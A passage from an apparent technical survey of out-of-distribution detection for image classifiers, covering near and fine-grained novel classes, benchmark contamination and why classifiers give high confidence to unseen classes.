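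With these definitions, the gap was small or absent. In the CIFAR experiment, MSP had an AUROC of 72.2% on the near classes, compared with 74.9% on house numbers, 70.5% on room and building scenes and 70.7% on textures. In the ImageNet experiment, it had 77.5% on the near classes, compared with 80.7% on food, 83.1% on assorted objects and 83.3% on places. The average gap in the ImageNet experiment was 4.8 points, compared with 6.8 on OpenOOD's ImageNet-200. These two ImageNet tests used different classes and networks, so the grouping may not account for the whole difference.

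Kim and colleagues also found that some older far sets were easy for a reason unrelated to their content. The popular small version of LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, contained visible noise from poor resizing. Earlier work had reported an AUROC of 98.2% for a Mahalanobis detector separating these pictures from CIFAR-100. When Kim and colleagues resized LSUN properly and tested the detector with their 40 known CIFAR classes, its AUROC was 51.8%. The known classes had changed too, but the size of the drop suggests that the detector had mostly been recognising the noise. OpenOOD leaves out the faulty version.

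### Sorting datasets by similarity in CLIP

Class names don't capture how similar two collections look. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, instead measured similarity with CLIP, which represents pictures and text as points in a shared space. They calculated four distances between each unfamiliar dataset and the training data:

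- Fréchet distance and maximum mean discrepancy, which both compare the two collections as a whole
- The average angle between an unfamiliar picture and the nearest class average
- The average match between an unfamiliar picture and the closest class description, such as "a photo of a dog"

A clustering algorithm then sorted the datasets into near, mid and far groups. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the near group contained Tiny ImageNet and the other CIFAR dataset, as in OpenOOD. House numbers moved to the mid group, along with two scene collections, LSUN and iSUN, while Places365 and textures were far. Their placement in the far group is evidence against the idea that Places365 and textures are hard for CIFAR-100 classifiers because they are close to the CIFAR-100 classes. However, closeness measured with CLIP may differ from closeness for a CIFAR-100 classifier.

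Whether a dataset counts as near or far depends on the training data. For a classifier trained on Tiny ImageNet, house numbers were far, while the LSUN and iSUN scenes and both CIFAR datasets were near.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared detectors on VGG-13, a convolutional network that they trained from scratch, and on a vision transformer that had learned from other data before they fine-tuned it. For each group, they looked for the detectors that were statistically tied for best:

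| Group | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, max-logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA |
| Mid and far | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel PCA |

These methods led most consistently, though the exact ties varied with the training data. NNGuide uses similarity to stored training examples, fDBD uses the distance to the decision boundaries, and CTM compares a picture's features with a typical example of each class. GradNorm uses the size of the network's gradients. Kernel PCA measures how well the main patterns in the training features reproduce a new picture's features.

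On the convolutional network, confidence-based scores were among the best for near pictures and fell behind on the others. This is consistent with near pictures being their weakness, because a score can be the best available and still perform badly. In OpenOOD's CIFAR-100 results, the feature-based detector likewise matched MSP on near pictures and beat it on far ones.

The transformer result is less certain, because GradNorm's success may not carry over to other transformers. In Shin and Kim's tests on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, GradNorm had AUROCs of 39.3% on near-distribution images and 41.8% on far ones, both worse than guessing. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used smaller datasets, and GradNorm benefited particularly when they first filtered the features to keep the main directions of the predicted class.

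The study is better suited to ranking detectors than to measuring the near/far gap. Its metric is the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, which measures how often a system accepts a wrong answer, averaged over all thresholds. The metric rises with the share of unfamiliar pictures in the test, so its values are not directly comparable across datasets of different sizes. The results also depend on using CLIP and on the choice of three groups. The mid group for the CIFAR classifiers includes a resized version of LSUN, so resizing noise may have affected some of those results.

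### How confident the classifier is about near classes

AUROC compares rankings and does not show how confident a classifier is on an unseen class. Kim and colleagues plotted the distribution of MSP for their ResNet-152 ImageNet classifier. Near pictures generally had higher values than far ones, and slightly higher values than pictures of known classes that the classifier got wrong. Raising the threshold to flag more near pictures would therefore also flag many of those misclassified pictures.

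Kim and colleagues also give the area under the risk-coverage curve, a related measure for which lower is better. It was 0.283 for separating correct answers from near pictures and 0.042 for separating correct answers from the classifier's mistakes. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the test had 10,000 near pictures but only about 1,900 mistakes, and more errors raise the measure even if the ranking is equally good.

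They repeated the test with a *deep ensemble*, which averages the probabilities from five separately trained networks. The ensemble still gave near pictures slightly higher confidence than its own mistakes, although disagreement among the networks about an unseen class could have lowered the average confidence. Its near AUROC was 79.1%, compared with 77.5% for a single network.

In the CIFAR experiment, Kim and colleagues averaged the softmax output over the pictures in each unseen class. The near classes received relatively high probabilities for the known classes in their own broad group. The ensemble's probabilities for the near classes were close to a single network's, even though its near AUROC was 3.4 points higher. Kim and colleagues conclude that the ensemble improved the ranking by becoming more confident about familiar pictures, not less confident about near ones.

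The networks usually spread their probability more widely across the known classes for far pictures, but for many kinds of texture they concentrated it on one class, "forest". This may partly explain why MSP does so badly on textures with classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, which also has a forest class.

### Known classes in the unfamiliar test sets

Benchmarks count some correct decisions on near pictures as errors. *In or Out?* inspected 400 random pictures from each of the popular test sets for ImageNet and found that many contained a known class. Sometimes the dataset's label overlapped with an ImageNet class, as with "rainbow lorikeet" and "lorikeet". Other pictures had a known object in the background. One labelled "striped" showed a zebra, so a detector that correctly accepted it would be marked wrong.

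They created NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", to avoid this problem. It has 5,879 pictures in 64 classes, and they checked each picture individually. They also released cleaned samples of the older sets. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared full and cleaned sets using EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, and reported the lowest FPR95 among 21 detectors:

| Dataset | OpenOOD group | Pictures with a known class | FPR95, full set | FPR95, cleaned sample |
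|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Near | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| NINCO | Near | None by design | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| Textures | Far | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist | Far | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Cleaning hardly changes the gap between the near and far sets because both groups contain known classes. The average FPR95 falls by about 4.5 points in each group, so the gap stays at just under 16 points. The near sets look harder relative to the far sets after cleaning, because their average FPR95 is about four times as high, up from less than three times.

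The cleaned figures also help explain why NINCO sometimes looks easier than Textures. On the full sets, EVA02-L had an AUROC of 96.7% for NINCO and 94.1% for Textures. On the cleaned sample of Textures, it reached 98.3%, which is higher than its NINCO score, as expected.

SSB-hard improves little even though 41.6% of its pictures contain known classes. A detector that flagged every unseen class and accepted 95% of these known-class pictures, as it does for ordinary ImageNet pictures, would have an FPR95 of 0.95 × 41.6%, or 39.5%. The actual figure was only 33.1%, so the detector must have flagged many of the known-class pictures. Some show the known object only in the background or partly hidden, which could make them look unfamiliar.

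These comparisons are limited because the cleaned SSB-hard sample has only 208 pictures, so its FPR95 could be off by several points, and because the best detector was usually not a confidence-based score. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports that MSP on ResNet-50 has AUROCs of 88.4% on iNaturalist, 84.9% on OpenImage-O and 82.4% on Textures. AUROC falls as contamination rises across these three datasets, so mislabelled pictures may be lowering MSP's results on far-distribution data too.

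NINCO also shows how much difficulty varies within a single clean dataset. A vision transformer with a Mahalanobis detector was the best combination on average in *In or Out?*, but it accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, often mistaking them for sea lions. It also accepted 84% of doughnuts, often as bagels, and 73% of chicken quesadillas, often as burritos. The fur seals can be recognised, since a similar network trained on the larger ImageNet-21K, which has a fur seal class, identified 92% of them correctly.

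Rozumnyi and colleagues built an even harder near set from errors in ImageNet. They started with 2,597 validation pictures that an earlier project could not assign to any ImageNet class. Human annotators, helped by image search and AI-generated descriptions, identified 655 that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes. One showed a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, but was labelled "electric ray" in ImageNet. These pictures went through the same collection process as the pictures of known classes, so a detector can't rely on differences between data sources.

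MSP had an AUROC of 72% to 76% on this set across all eight networks. Even the best detector for EVA02-L had an FPR95 of 65.0%, nearly four times its FPR95 on NINCO. The set is harder than a typical sample of near-distribution pictures because every picture in it had already led ImageNet's annotators to accept a wrong label.

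## What happens when the new class differs only in fine detail?

Suppose a birdwatching app can name 100 species, and a user photographs a bird of another species. The new bird has wings, feathers and a bill like the others, and may differ from one known species only in the shape of its bill or the colour of its feet. This is *fine-grained* novelty, in which the known and unseen classes are all varieties of the same thing. The app's network learned to respond to bills and feathers, so it can compute almost the same features for the new bird as for a known one.

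New classes that differ only in fine detail are usually much harder to detect than unrelated objects. In tests on birds, butterflies, cars and aircraft, MSP wrongly accepted about two-thirds of the unseen varieties but only about a fifth of the pictures of unrelated objects. But confidence-based scores did better on unseen plankton than on unrelated pictures.

### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) built the Semantic Shift Benchmark in *Open-Set Recognition* to test new-class detection while changing as little else in the pictures as possible. Each of its four parts has easy and hard unseen classes. Vaze and colleagues set the difficulty from descriptions of the classes rather than from detectors' results, so the benchmark avoids the circularity in OpenOOD's ImageNet groups.

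The bird part uses CUB, a collection of pictures of 200 species with labels for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Each species has a list of how often each attribute appears in its pictures, and the similarity of two species is the cosine between their lists. Suppose there were only three attributes, and a known species showed them in 90%, 80% and 0% of its pictures. An unseen species with 80%, 90% and 0% would have a similarity of 0.99 to it, and one with 0%, 20% and 90% would have 0.14.

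An unseen bird species counts as more difficult the more it resembles its closest match among the known species. Vaze and colleagues drew a million random sets of 100 known species and kept the set that made the remaining, unseen species most difficult. A typical new bird may therefore be easier to detect than their results suggest.

For cars and aircraft, the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) bases difficulty on the class names, which give details such as make, model and year. For ImageNet, it uses WordNet, the tree of categories from which ImageNet takes its classes. Each unseen class's score is the total number of steps in the tree from that class to all 1,000 known classes. The easy set contains 1,000 classes with high totals, and the hard set contains 1,000 with low totals. The hard set, called SSB-hard, is one of OpenOOD's near sets.

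The table gives the AUROC of the max-logit score on a ResNet-50. The figures for cars come from *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, which used the same benchmark.

| Known classes | Easy unseen classes | Hard unseen classes | AUROC, easy | AUROC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bird species | Fewer attributes in common with a known species | More attributes in common | 88.3% | 79.3% |
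| 98 cars | Same make, different model | Same make and model, different body type or year | 94.0% | 82.2% |
| 50 aircraft variants | Different manufacturer | Same manufacturer, sometimes the same family | 90.7% | 82.3% |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | Far away in the tree | Close in the tree | 78.7% | 72.8% |

Detectors score between 6 and 12 points lower on the hard classes than on the easy ones. The gap is smallest on ImageNet, perhaps because the total distance to all 1,000 classes is a crude measure of resemblance. An unseen class that closely resembles one known class would still count as easy if it were far from all the others.

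How closely the unseen classes resemble the training classes matters much more than how many there are. When Vaze and colleagues increased the number of randomly chosen unseen ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 10,000, AUROC fell by only about 0.6 points.

The choice of confidence-based score also makes little difference. On the hard bird species, *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* reports AUROCs of 79.4% for MSP, 79.3% for max-logit and 79.1% for energy.

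### Unseen varieties compared with unrelated objects

Even the easy classes in the bird, car and aircraft tests are other birds, cars and aircraft. In *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) compared unseen varieties with entirely different objects. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on birds, butterflies, cars or aircraft, each time holding out some classes at random. The bird classifier, for example, was trained on 200 classes, with another 55 held out. They tested each classifier on its held-out classes and on pictures from the other three collections.

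The table shows FPR95, averaged over three random choices of held-out classes.

| Known classes | MSP, unrelated objects | MSP, held-out classes | Energy, unrelated objects | Energy, held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 31.3% | 77.6% | 22.9% | 80.8% |
| Butterflies | 11.5% | 67.2% | 4.6% | 69.4% |
| Cars | 12.6% | 43.9% | 0.6% | 56.2% |
| Aircraft | 28.8% | 78.6% | 17.0% | 79.7% |

In all four cases, replacing MSP with energy made unrelated objects easier to detect and held-out classes harder to detect. An engineer who tested only on unrelated objects would conclude that energy was the better score. For the car classifier, switching to energy would reduce errors on unrelated objects from 12.6% to almost nothing but raise errors on unseen cars by 12 points.

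AUROC understates the problem. With the bird classifier, MSP averaged 77.1% AUROC on held-out classes, but at the standard threshold it accepted more than three-quarters of the inputs from those classes.

These results may even be slightly optimistic. Zhang and colleagues started from networks already trained on ImageNet, so some of the "unseen" varieties may have been familiar to the networks. Vaze and colleagues avoided ImageNet training in their own bird, car and aircraft tests because its classes overlap with those collections. They started instead from a network trained without labels on photographs of places.

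### The plankton exception

Plankton researchers need to pick out particular organisms from images that also contain other species, bubbles and debris. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, Han, He and colleagues (2025) tested 22 detectors on this task using images from Daya Bay in Shenzhen, China. They trained networks from scratch on 54 categories and used 26 other categories, nearly all plankton, as near-distribution input. They also used two groups of far-distribution input, one with 12 categories such as bubbles, particles and fish eggs, and one with seven ordinary image collections, including CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits.

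The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-50. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far a picture's features lie from the nearest known class. ViM combines the energy score with a measure of how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training data.

| Detector | Other plankton (near) | Bubbles and particles (far) | Ordinary image collections (far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.4% | 92.2% | 81.4% |
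| Energy | 93.8% | 90.4% | 60.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 85.6% | 93.3% | 99.98% |
| ViM | 94.0% | 97.0% | 99.98% |

MSP and energy rejected the unseen plankton more often than the ordinary pictures, the reverse of the usual order. At the standard threshold, the energy score accepted 31.6% of the plankton and 84.5% of the ordinary pictures. The Mahalanobis detector accepted 74.2% of the plankton and almost none of the ordinary pictures.

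Vaze and colleagues saw a smaller reversal with a classifier trained on CIFAR-100. Its max-logit score had an AUROC of 77.7% against CIFAR-10 but only 73.5% against random noise.

The good results on other plankton are hard to interpret because the near group is so mixed. Han and colleagues chose its categories partly because they were rarer or less important to monitor. Some, such as fish larvae, differ a great deal from most known classes. Others differ by a single detail, as with the small crustacean "Cyclopoid Type A", which is a known class when it has an egg and an unseen class when it doesn't. An average over all 26 categories can hide poor results on the closest pairs. Even with an AUROC of 93.4%, MSP accepted 42.3% of the near group.

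### Does a more accurate classifier detect new classes better?

Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers that were more accurate on their training classes also tended to do better on unseen ones, although fitting the training classes closely might be expected to hurt performance on everything else. They trained three methods on small collections of digits and everyday objects, and the correlation between accuracy on known classes and AUROC on unseen ones was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

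Some of this correlation comes from differences between the datasets. Handwritten digits, for example, are easy to classify and also easy to tell apart from unseen digits. Vaze and colleagues ran a fairer test by keeping the dataset fixed, with 20 known classes from Tiny ImageNet, and improving the classifier. Longer training, more varied training images and other standard techniques raised accuracy from 64.3% to 84.2% and the AUROC of the max-logit score from 69.6% to 83.0%.

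Accuracy and AUROC did not always rise by similar amounts. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less certain answers, raised accuracy by 1.7 points and AUROC by 4.6. Some training techniques may therefore improve detection for reasons other than accuracy.

On ImageNet, the correlation across different types of network was 0.88 for the hard classes and 0.63 for the easy ones. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 for both. A vision transformer did not fit the pattern, but it had trained on some of the supposedly unseen classes.

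Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation through *calibration*. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Cross-entropy training with unlimited data would produce perfect calibration, so they expect a more accurate classifier to be better calibrated and to give low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. This explanation is incomplete because calibration describes how often the classifier is right about known classes, which doesn't guarantee low confidence on a class it was never trained to predict.

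Their feature measurements offer a second explanation. As a CIFAR-10 classifier trained, the feature vectors of known classes grew much longer than those of unseen classes. Max-logit depends on feature length, so further training could make known and unseen classes easier to separate.

Later results are less consistent. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, co-authored by Vaze and Han, reports a positive relationship between accuracy and detection on small datasets but an inverse one on large datasets. This paper compares training methods, whereas the earlier ImageNet test compared types of network, so higher accuracy could help in one comparison and not in the other.

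Han and colleagues tested the relationship between classification accuracy and detection performance on plankton, using five detectors on each of four networks. The rank correlation was 0.67 for unseen plankton and 0.61 for bubbles and particles. For ordinary pictures it was 0.25, which could easily be due to chance. But the 20 results include only four different accuracies, one per network. Three were between 94.9% and 96.2%, and the fourth, from a vision transformer, was 90.5%. The correlation may mostly reflect a difference between the transformer and the other networks.

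High accuracy on known classes is not enough to reliably detect new classes that differ only in fine detail. Vaze and colleagues trained a car classifier that named 97.1% of known cars correctly, but its AUROC for detecting the hard unseen cars was only about 82%.

### When is a variety a new class?

All these tests assume that the list of known classes makes clear what would count as a new one. Vaze and colleagues describe a classifier trained on a Labrador and a British Shorthair cat, then shown a Poodle and a Sphynx cat. The training labels could refer to breeds, in which case both new animals belong to new classes, or simply to dogs and cats, in which case neither does.

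The dog-and-vehicle classifier in *ImageNet-OOD* raises the same problem, since it may treat a cat as just an unfamiliar-looking animal. Yang and colleagues call this a "semantically-grounded covariate shift".

This *granularity problem* affects standard benchmarks too. CIFAR-10 has a cat class, and the usual test counts the leopards in CIFAR-100 as unseen. In *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, Zhang and colleagues ask whether a classifier trained on cats should flag a leopard or recognise it as a kind of cat. Research on *subpopulation shift*, where a known category includes new varieties at test time, treats recognition as correct. Some of the errors counted against a detector on near-distribution images may therefore be sensible generalisation.

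One solution is to train on many closely related classes. Labels for 100 bird species give much better evidence that species is the distinction that matters. Vaze et al. and Zhang et al. both use fine-grained datasets for this reason.

Yang and colleagues instead removed ambiguous classes from their test set. They replaced each ImageNet class with the broader WordNet category just below an ancestor it shares with another ImageNet class, then excluded unseen classes that fell inside these broader categories. In the two-class example, "dog" becomes "animal", which excludes cats. They also removed all living things, because WordNet mixes scientific and everyday categories. "Herbivore", for instance, contains pictures of cattle but is not an ancestor of "cattle" in the tree. This test is cleaner, but it can't measure how well a detector identifies new species.

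Fine-grained labels don't remove all the ambiguity either. Vaze and colleagues found that difficulty was hardest to define for cars, because cars with different names or years don't always look different. Birds of one species can also look different depending on age and sex. A network could score a young bird of a known species as less familiar than an adult of an unseen one.

Sometimes an image lacks the information needed to tell a new class from a known one. Yang and colleagues give the example of violins and violas, which people can barely distinguish without comparing their sizes side by side. If a photograph doesn't indicate size, no score computed from it can reliably show which instrument is new.

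### Measuring degrees of novelty

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares the problem to the Sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains of sand someone can remove from a heap before it stops being a heap. Its benchmark, IS-OOD, replaces the yes-or-no label with separate measurements of how much a picture's content and appearance differ from those in ImageNet-1K.

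CLIP represents each picture or caption as a list of numbers, and both measurements start from that list. The method multiplies the list by a matrix W, then treats the first half of the result as content and the second half as appearance. W is approximately orthogonal, so it rotates the list without losing information.

The researchers trained W on captions because they could easily change one part and keep the rest. For example, "a photo of a dog" and "a sketch of a dog" differ in style, while "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a truck" differ in class. Training adjusts W so that the content halves are closer for the two dog captions and the appearance halves are closer for the two photo captions. Since CLIP places pictures near matching captions, the same W can also split pictures into content and appearance.

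The semantic shift of a picture x is its distance from the ImageNet-1K picture with the most similar content:

D_sem(x) = min over y of d(x_sem, y_sem)

Here y ranges over the ImageNet-1K pictures, x_sem and y_sem are the content halves, and d is cosine distance, which is smallest when two vectors point in the same direction. The covariate shift uses the appearance halves in the same way. The picture nearest in content may not be the nearest in appearance.

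The researchers divided pictures from ImageNet-21K into eight levels of each shift, giving 64 groups. Low levels of semantic shift include subspecies of known animals, while high levels include objects such as gaskets. The researchers also generated pictures in more styles, including papercuts, to test larger changes in appearance.

The table shows how many points AUROC changed, on average, with each additional level. The classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K.

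| Detector | Semantic shift, ImageNet-21K | Covariate shift, ImageNet-21K | Semantic shift, generated | Covariate shift, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | +5.6 | −2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| ODIN | +5.3 | −0.5 | +2.7 | +0.7 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 |
| GradNorm | +1.3 | −0.6 | +2.9 | −0.7 |

MSP gained 5.6 points per semantic level, or about 39 points from the lowest level to the highest. This supports the view that new classes are hard to detect when they resemble known ones, without relying on a sharp division between near and far classes. GradNorm gained much less on ImageNet-21K.

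Covariate shift had a smaller effect, and whether it helped or hurt detection depended on the images. On ImageNet-21K, an unusual appearance generally made unseen classes slightly harder to detect. The researchers suggest that it made the content harder for the network to extract. With the generated images, a stronger style often made detection easier, perhaps because the style itself was unfamiliar to the network. This effect was very small for MSP.

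Effect sizes in the two collections are not directly comparable. The researchers used the text prompts, not the finished images, to measure shift in the generated pictures, so a given level may not represent the same amount of change in both collections.

IS-OOD also can't show which differences matter for a particular task. For example, the researchers consider the labels "African elephant" and "African bush elephant" too similar to justify calling one of them unfamiliar, but a wildlife survey might need to tell them apart. The lowest semantic levels can therefore mix pictures that one user would want a detector to accept with pictures that another would want flagged.

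## Why is the classifier confident about classes it has never seen?

A classifier trained on dogs, cats and horses can label a fox as a dog with almost total confidence, partly because its confidence reflects only how far one known class outscores the others. The fox also has many of the features the classifier learned to associate with dogs, such as a long muzzle and pointed ears. In the worst case, the classifier computes exactly the same features for the fox as for some dog, so any score based on those features is the same for both.

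The fix depends on which of these causes is at work. A better score can help if the features still differ between foxes and dogs. Otherwise, the network needs different features.

### Doubt about the label

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues argue that MSP responds to the wrong quantity, label uncertainty. A detector needs the probability that a picture comes from a different distribution. Both are often high for unrelated pictures, but either can be high without the other:

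| | One known class clearly fits best | Several known classes fit about equally |
|---|---|---|
| Known class | A dog facing the camera (MSP accepts it, correctly) | A dog and a cat on a sofa (MSP flags it, wrongly) |
| Unseen class | A fox that looks like a dog (MSP accepts it, wrongly) | A rabbit that looks a little like a cat and a little like a dog (MSP flags it, correctly) |

Many ImageNet pictures, like the one of the dog and the cat, show objects from several classes but have only one official label. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find the pictures with more than one correct label, then tested ResNets, vision transformers and DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large network trained on internet-scale data. The networks were much less certain about these pictures than about other ImageNet pictures. Logit-based scores could barely separate the multi-label pictures from ImageNet-OOD,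 a set of unseen classes, with an AUROC of only about 60%. Because the pictures were hand-picked, this figure doesn't describe typical performance, but it does show that the scores react strongly to ambiguity in pictures from the training distribution.

A detector can also confuse misclassified pictures of known classes with unfamiliar ones. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) examines classifiers trained on partly mislabelled data. Across its experiments, 93.2% of the misclassified known-class pictures had an MSP below the median. Their energy scores fell in the same range as those of unfamiliar pictures, while correctly classified pictures were easier to separate.

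The opposite error occurs when the classifier clearly favors one label for an unfamiliar picture. Li and colleagues give the example of the "striped" class in the Textures dataset. Logit-based scores did no better than chance at separating striped pictures from ImageNet pictures, and a ResNet-50 assigned very high confidence to many of the striped ones. Some of this confidence may be justified, since at least one of the striped pictures shows a zebra.

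Their smaller example avoids that problem. They trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, to distinguish automobiles from trucks in CIFAR-10, and then showed it dogs. It labelled the dogs as trucks, and its confidence scores for them had almost the same distribution as its scores for real trucks.

Dogs and trucks look nothing alike, but MSP has very little to work with when there are only two classes. If d is the difference between the two logits, then

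MSP = 1 / (1 + exp(−|d|))

so MSP is below 0.9 only when d lies between about −2.2 and 2.2. Every picture gets a position on a single line that runs from "clearly an automobile" to "clearly a truck". A dog has to land somewhere on this line, and nothing in the training loss pushes it towards the middle.

Li and colleagues also measured how often 14 larger networks make this error on ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist, with ImageNet as the familiar data. MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%. Max-logit, energy and softmax entropy (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread) each averaged over 60%. With a ResNet-50, MSP accepted 77.4% of ImageNet-OOD images.

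They attribute these figures to low uncertainty on unfamiliar pictures, but ambiguous familiar pictures also contribute. The threshold has to accept 95% of familiar pictures. If more than 5% of them are as ambiguous as the picture of the dog and cat on the sofa, the threshold drops to their MSP, and the detector accepts any unfamiliar picture that scores higher. An FPR95 of 66.5% therefore combines both kinds of error, and we can't tell from it which is more common.

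### Features that unseen classes share with known ones

Cross-entropy training rewards features that help separate the known classes. In the dog, cat and horse classifier, a long muzzle helps separate dogs from cats, and paws help separate dogs from horses. Foxes also have long muzzles and paws. A feature that separated dogs from foxes wouldn't lower the training loss, because no training picture shows a fox.

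The simplified confidence formula from Pearce and colleagues shows how small the effect on MSP can be. Suppose a typical familiar picture has a feature length r of 10 and a cosine c of 0.9 to its class vector, while a picture from a similar unseen class has a length of 9 and a cosine of 0.8. With ten classes, the unseen picture gets

MSP = 1 / [1 + 9 exp(−9 × (1/9 + 0.8))] = 1 / (1 + 9 × 0.000275) ≈ 0.998

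The familiar picture gets 0.9996. A detector can still separate the two if nearly all familiar pictures score above 0.998, but familiar pictures vary. A dog photographed from behind might also have a length of 9 and a cosine of 0.8, and the formula would then give the dog and the fox the same MSP. Max-logit and energy wouldn't separate them either, because under the same assumptions they also depend only on r, c and the number of classes.

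A classifier tends to confuse new classes with similar known ones, and with high confidence, which Lang (2024) calls the "familiarity trap" in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*. Shin and Kim's explanation of the gap between near and far pictures points to the same cause.

The *familiarity hypothesis* generalises a point from the filter account, that these detectors respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. It predicts that a detector may flag a dog as new if a fence hides most of it, because the familiar features are missing. It also predicts that if a fox stands next to a dog, the detector may accept the picture without detecting the unfamiliar fox, because the dog supplies all the familiar features.

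*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) accepts this description and proposes the *attenuation hypothesis* to explain it. For each class, training gives weights close to zero to the many features that are useful only for other classes. An unseen class may produce unusual values in those features, but the small weights remove most of this evidence before it reaches the logit.

Consider a lion shown to the dog, cat and horse classifier. Suppose the network has learned a "mane" feature because it helps to identify horses, and that the cat logit gives it almost no weight. The numbers here are invented:

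| Feature | Weight for "cat" | Typical cat | Lion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat-like face | 2 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Fur | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Mane | 0.05 | 0 | 4 |
| Cat logit | | 9.0 | 8.6 |

The mane is the clearest sign that the animal isn't an ordinary cat, yet it slightly raises the cat logit, by 0.2. It would also raise the horse logit and so lower MSP, but max-logit uses only the largest logit.

Rabinowitz and colleagues illustrate the effect with one ImageNet class and a large pretrained network, Hiera-H. They compared 40 pictures of the class with the NINCO pictures, which show classes the network never saw, that it most confidently assigned to that class. The average logit was 8.959 for the pictures of the class and 8.143 for the NINCO pictures. Their own score, COSTARR, compares both the raw and the weighted features with their averages for the predicted class, then multiplies the result by a rescaled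 logit. It averaged 0.647 for the pictures of the class and 0.369 for the NINCO pictures.

Two averages for one class don't show how well either score ranks individual pictures. But COSTARR uses the same features as the logit, so the example suggests the network computed some useful differences that the logit left out.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also point out that studies disagree about feature length. Some, including those by Pearce and Vaze, found that unseen classes have shorter features, but the PostMax detector relies on their features being longer. In networks where they are longer, a large enough value can make up for a small weight. If the lion's mane feature had a value of 40 instead of 4, it would add 2.0 to the cat logit, and the lion would score higher than the typical cat.

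### When the features are the same

A network sometimes maps an unseen picture to exactly the same features as a familiar one. Let h(x) be the features of picture x. Any score computed from the features can be written as s(x) = g(h(x)) for some function g.

If h(x) = h(x′), then s(x) = g(h(x)) = g(h(x′)) = s(x′).
Every threshold therefore accepts both pictures or flags both.

The proof covers MSP, max-logit and energy, because these scores are computed from the logits, which are computed from the features. It also covers Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors that use the last hidden layer, but not detectors that use earlier layers or the input image.

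Overlap can also be partial. Suppose a share q of unfamiliar pictures have features distributed exactly like those of familiar pictures, and the rest are perfectly separable. A score can do no better than guess on the overlapping share, so the highest possible AUROC is

(1 − q) × 100% + q × 50% = 100% − q × 50%

If a fifth of the unfamiliar pictures overlap in this way, no score based on the features can have an AUROC above 90%.

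Pearce and colleagues tried to measure how much overlap matters in practice. They trained ResNet-18 networks on each of five datasets, using the other four as unfamiliar data, and tested two detectors. The first used the entropy of the softmax output. The second fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the features of the training pictures and flagged any picture whose features fell where training pictures were rare.

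The second detector can catch pictures that the first one misses. When a picture's features lie far beyond a training cluster, on the side away from the decision boundary, softmax gives high confidence but the density is low. Pearce and colleagues therefore attributed the second detector's improvement over the first to failures of softmax, and its remaining gap from 100% to feature overlap.

| Training data | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density | Points lost to softmax | Points lost to overlap |
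|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 99.5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7% | 98.5% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| House numbers | 90.9% | 93.2% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4% | 92.6% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

The published table misprints the overlap on CIFAR-10 as 0.7. It should be 10.7, which is 100 − 89.3 and is the value needed to get the published mean of 7.4. The caption is also wrong to give *saturation* as the main cause, because saturation did not worsen these networks' performance. Saturation occurs when MSP is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1 for many pictures and can no longer rank them.

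On average, overlap caused a larger loss than softmax did. Overlap caused most of the loss for the three colour datasets, but softmax caused most of it for the two simple greyscale ones. For CIFAR-100, a loss of 17.5 points is what the formula above would give if 35% of the unfamiliar pictures overlapped completely with familiar ones.

These figures are weak evidence about near-distribution pictures. Pearce and colleagues chose mostly unrelated datasets, and the averages combine the only near pair, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with far ones. The softmax column also combines errors from ambiguous training pictures with overconfidence far from the training data.

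The overlap column also depends on an accurate density estimate, because any unfamiliar picture that the estimate misses counts as overlapping. A better detector might distinguish some of these pictures using the same features, so the true loss from overlap could be smaller than 7.4 points.

Pearce and colleagues repeated the test with networks pretrained on ImageNet, and the density detector reached an AUROC of at least 99.9% on all five new datasets, which included satellite images, pets and flowers. Overlap is therefore avoidable, at least between datasets as different as these.

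### Is the information missing or just unused?

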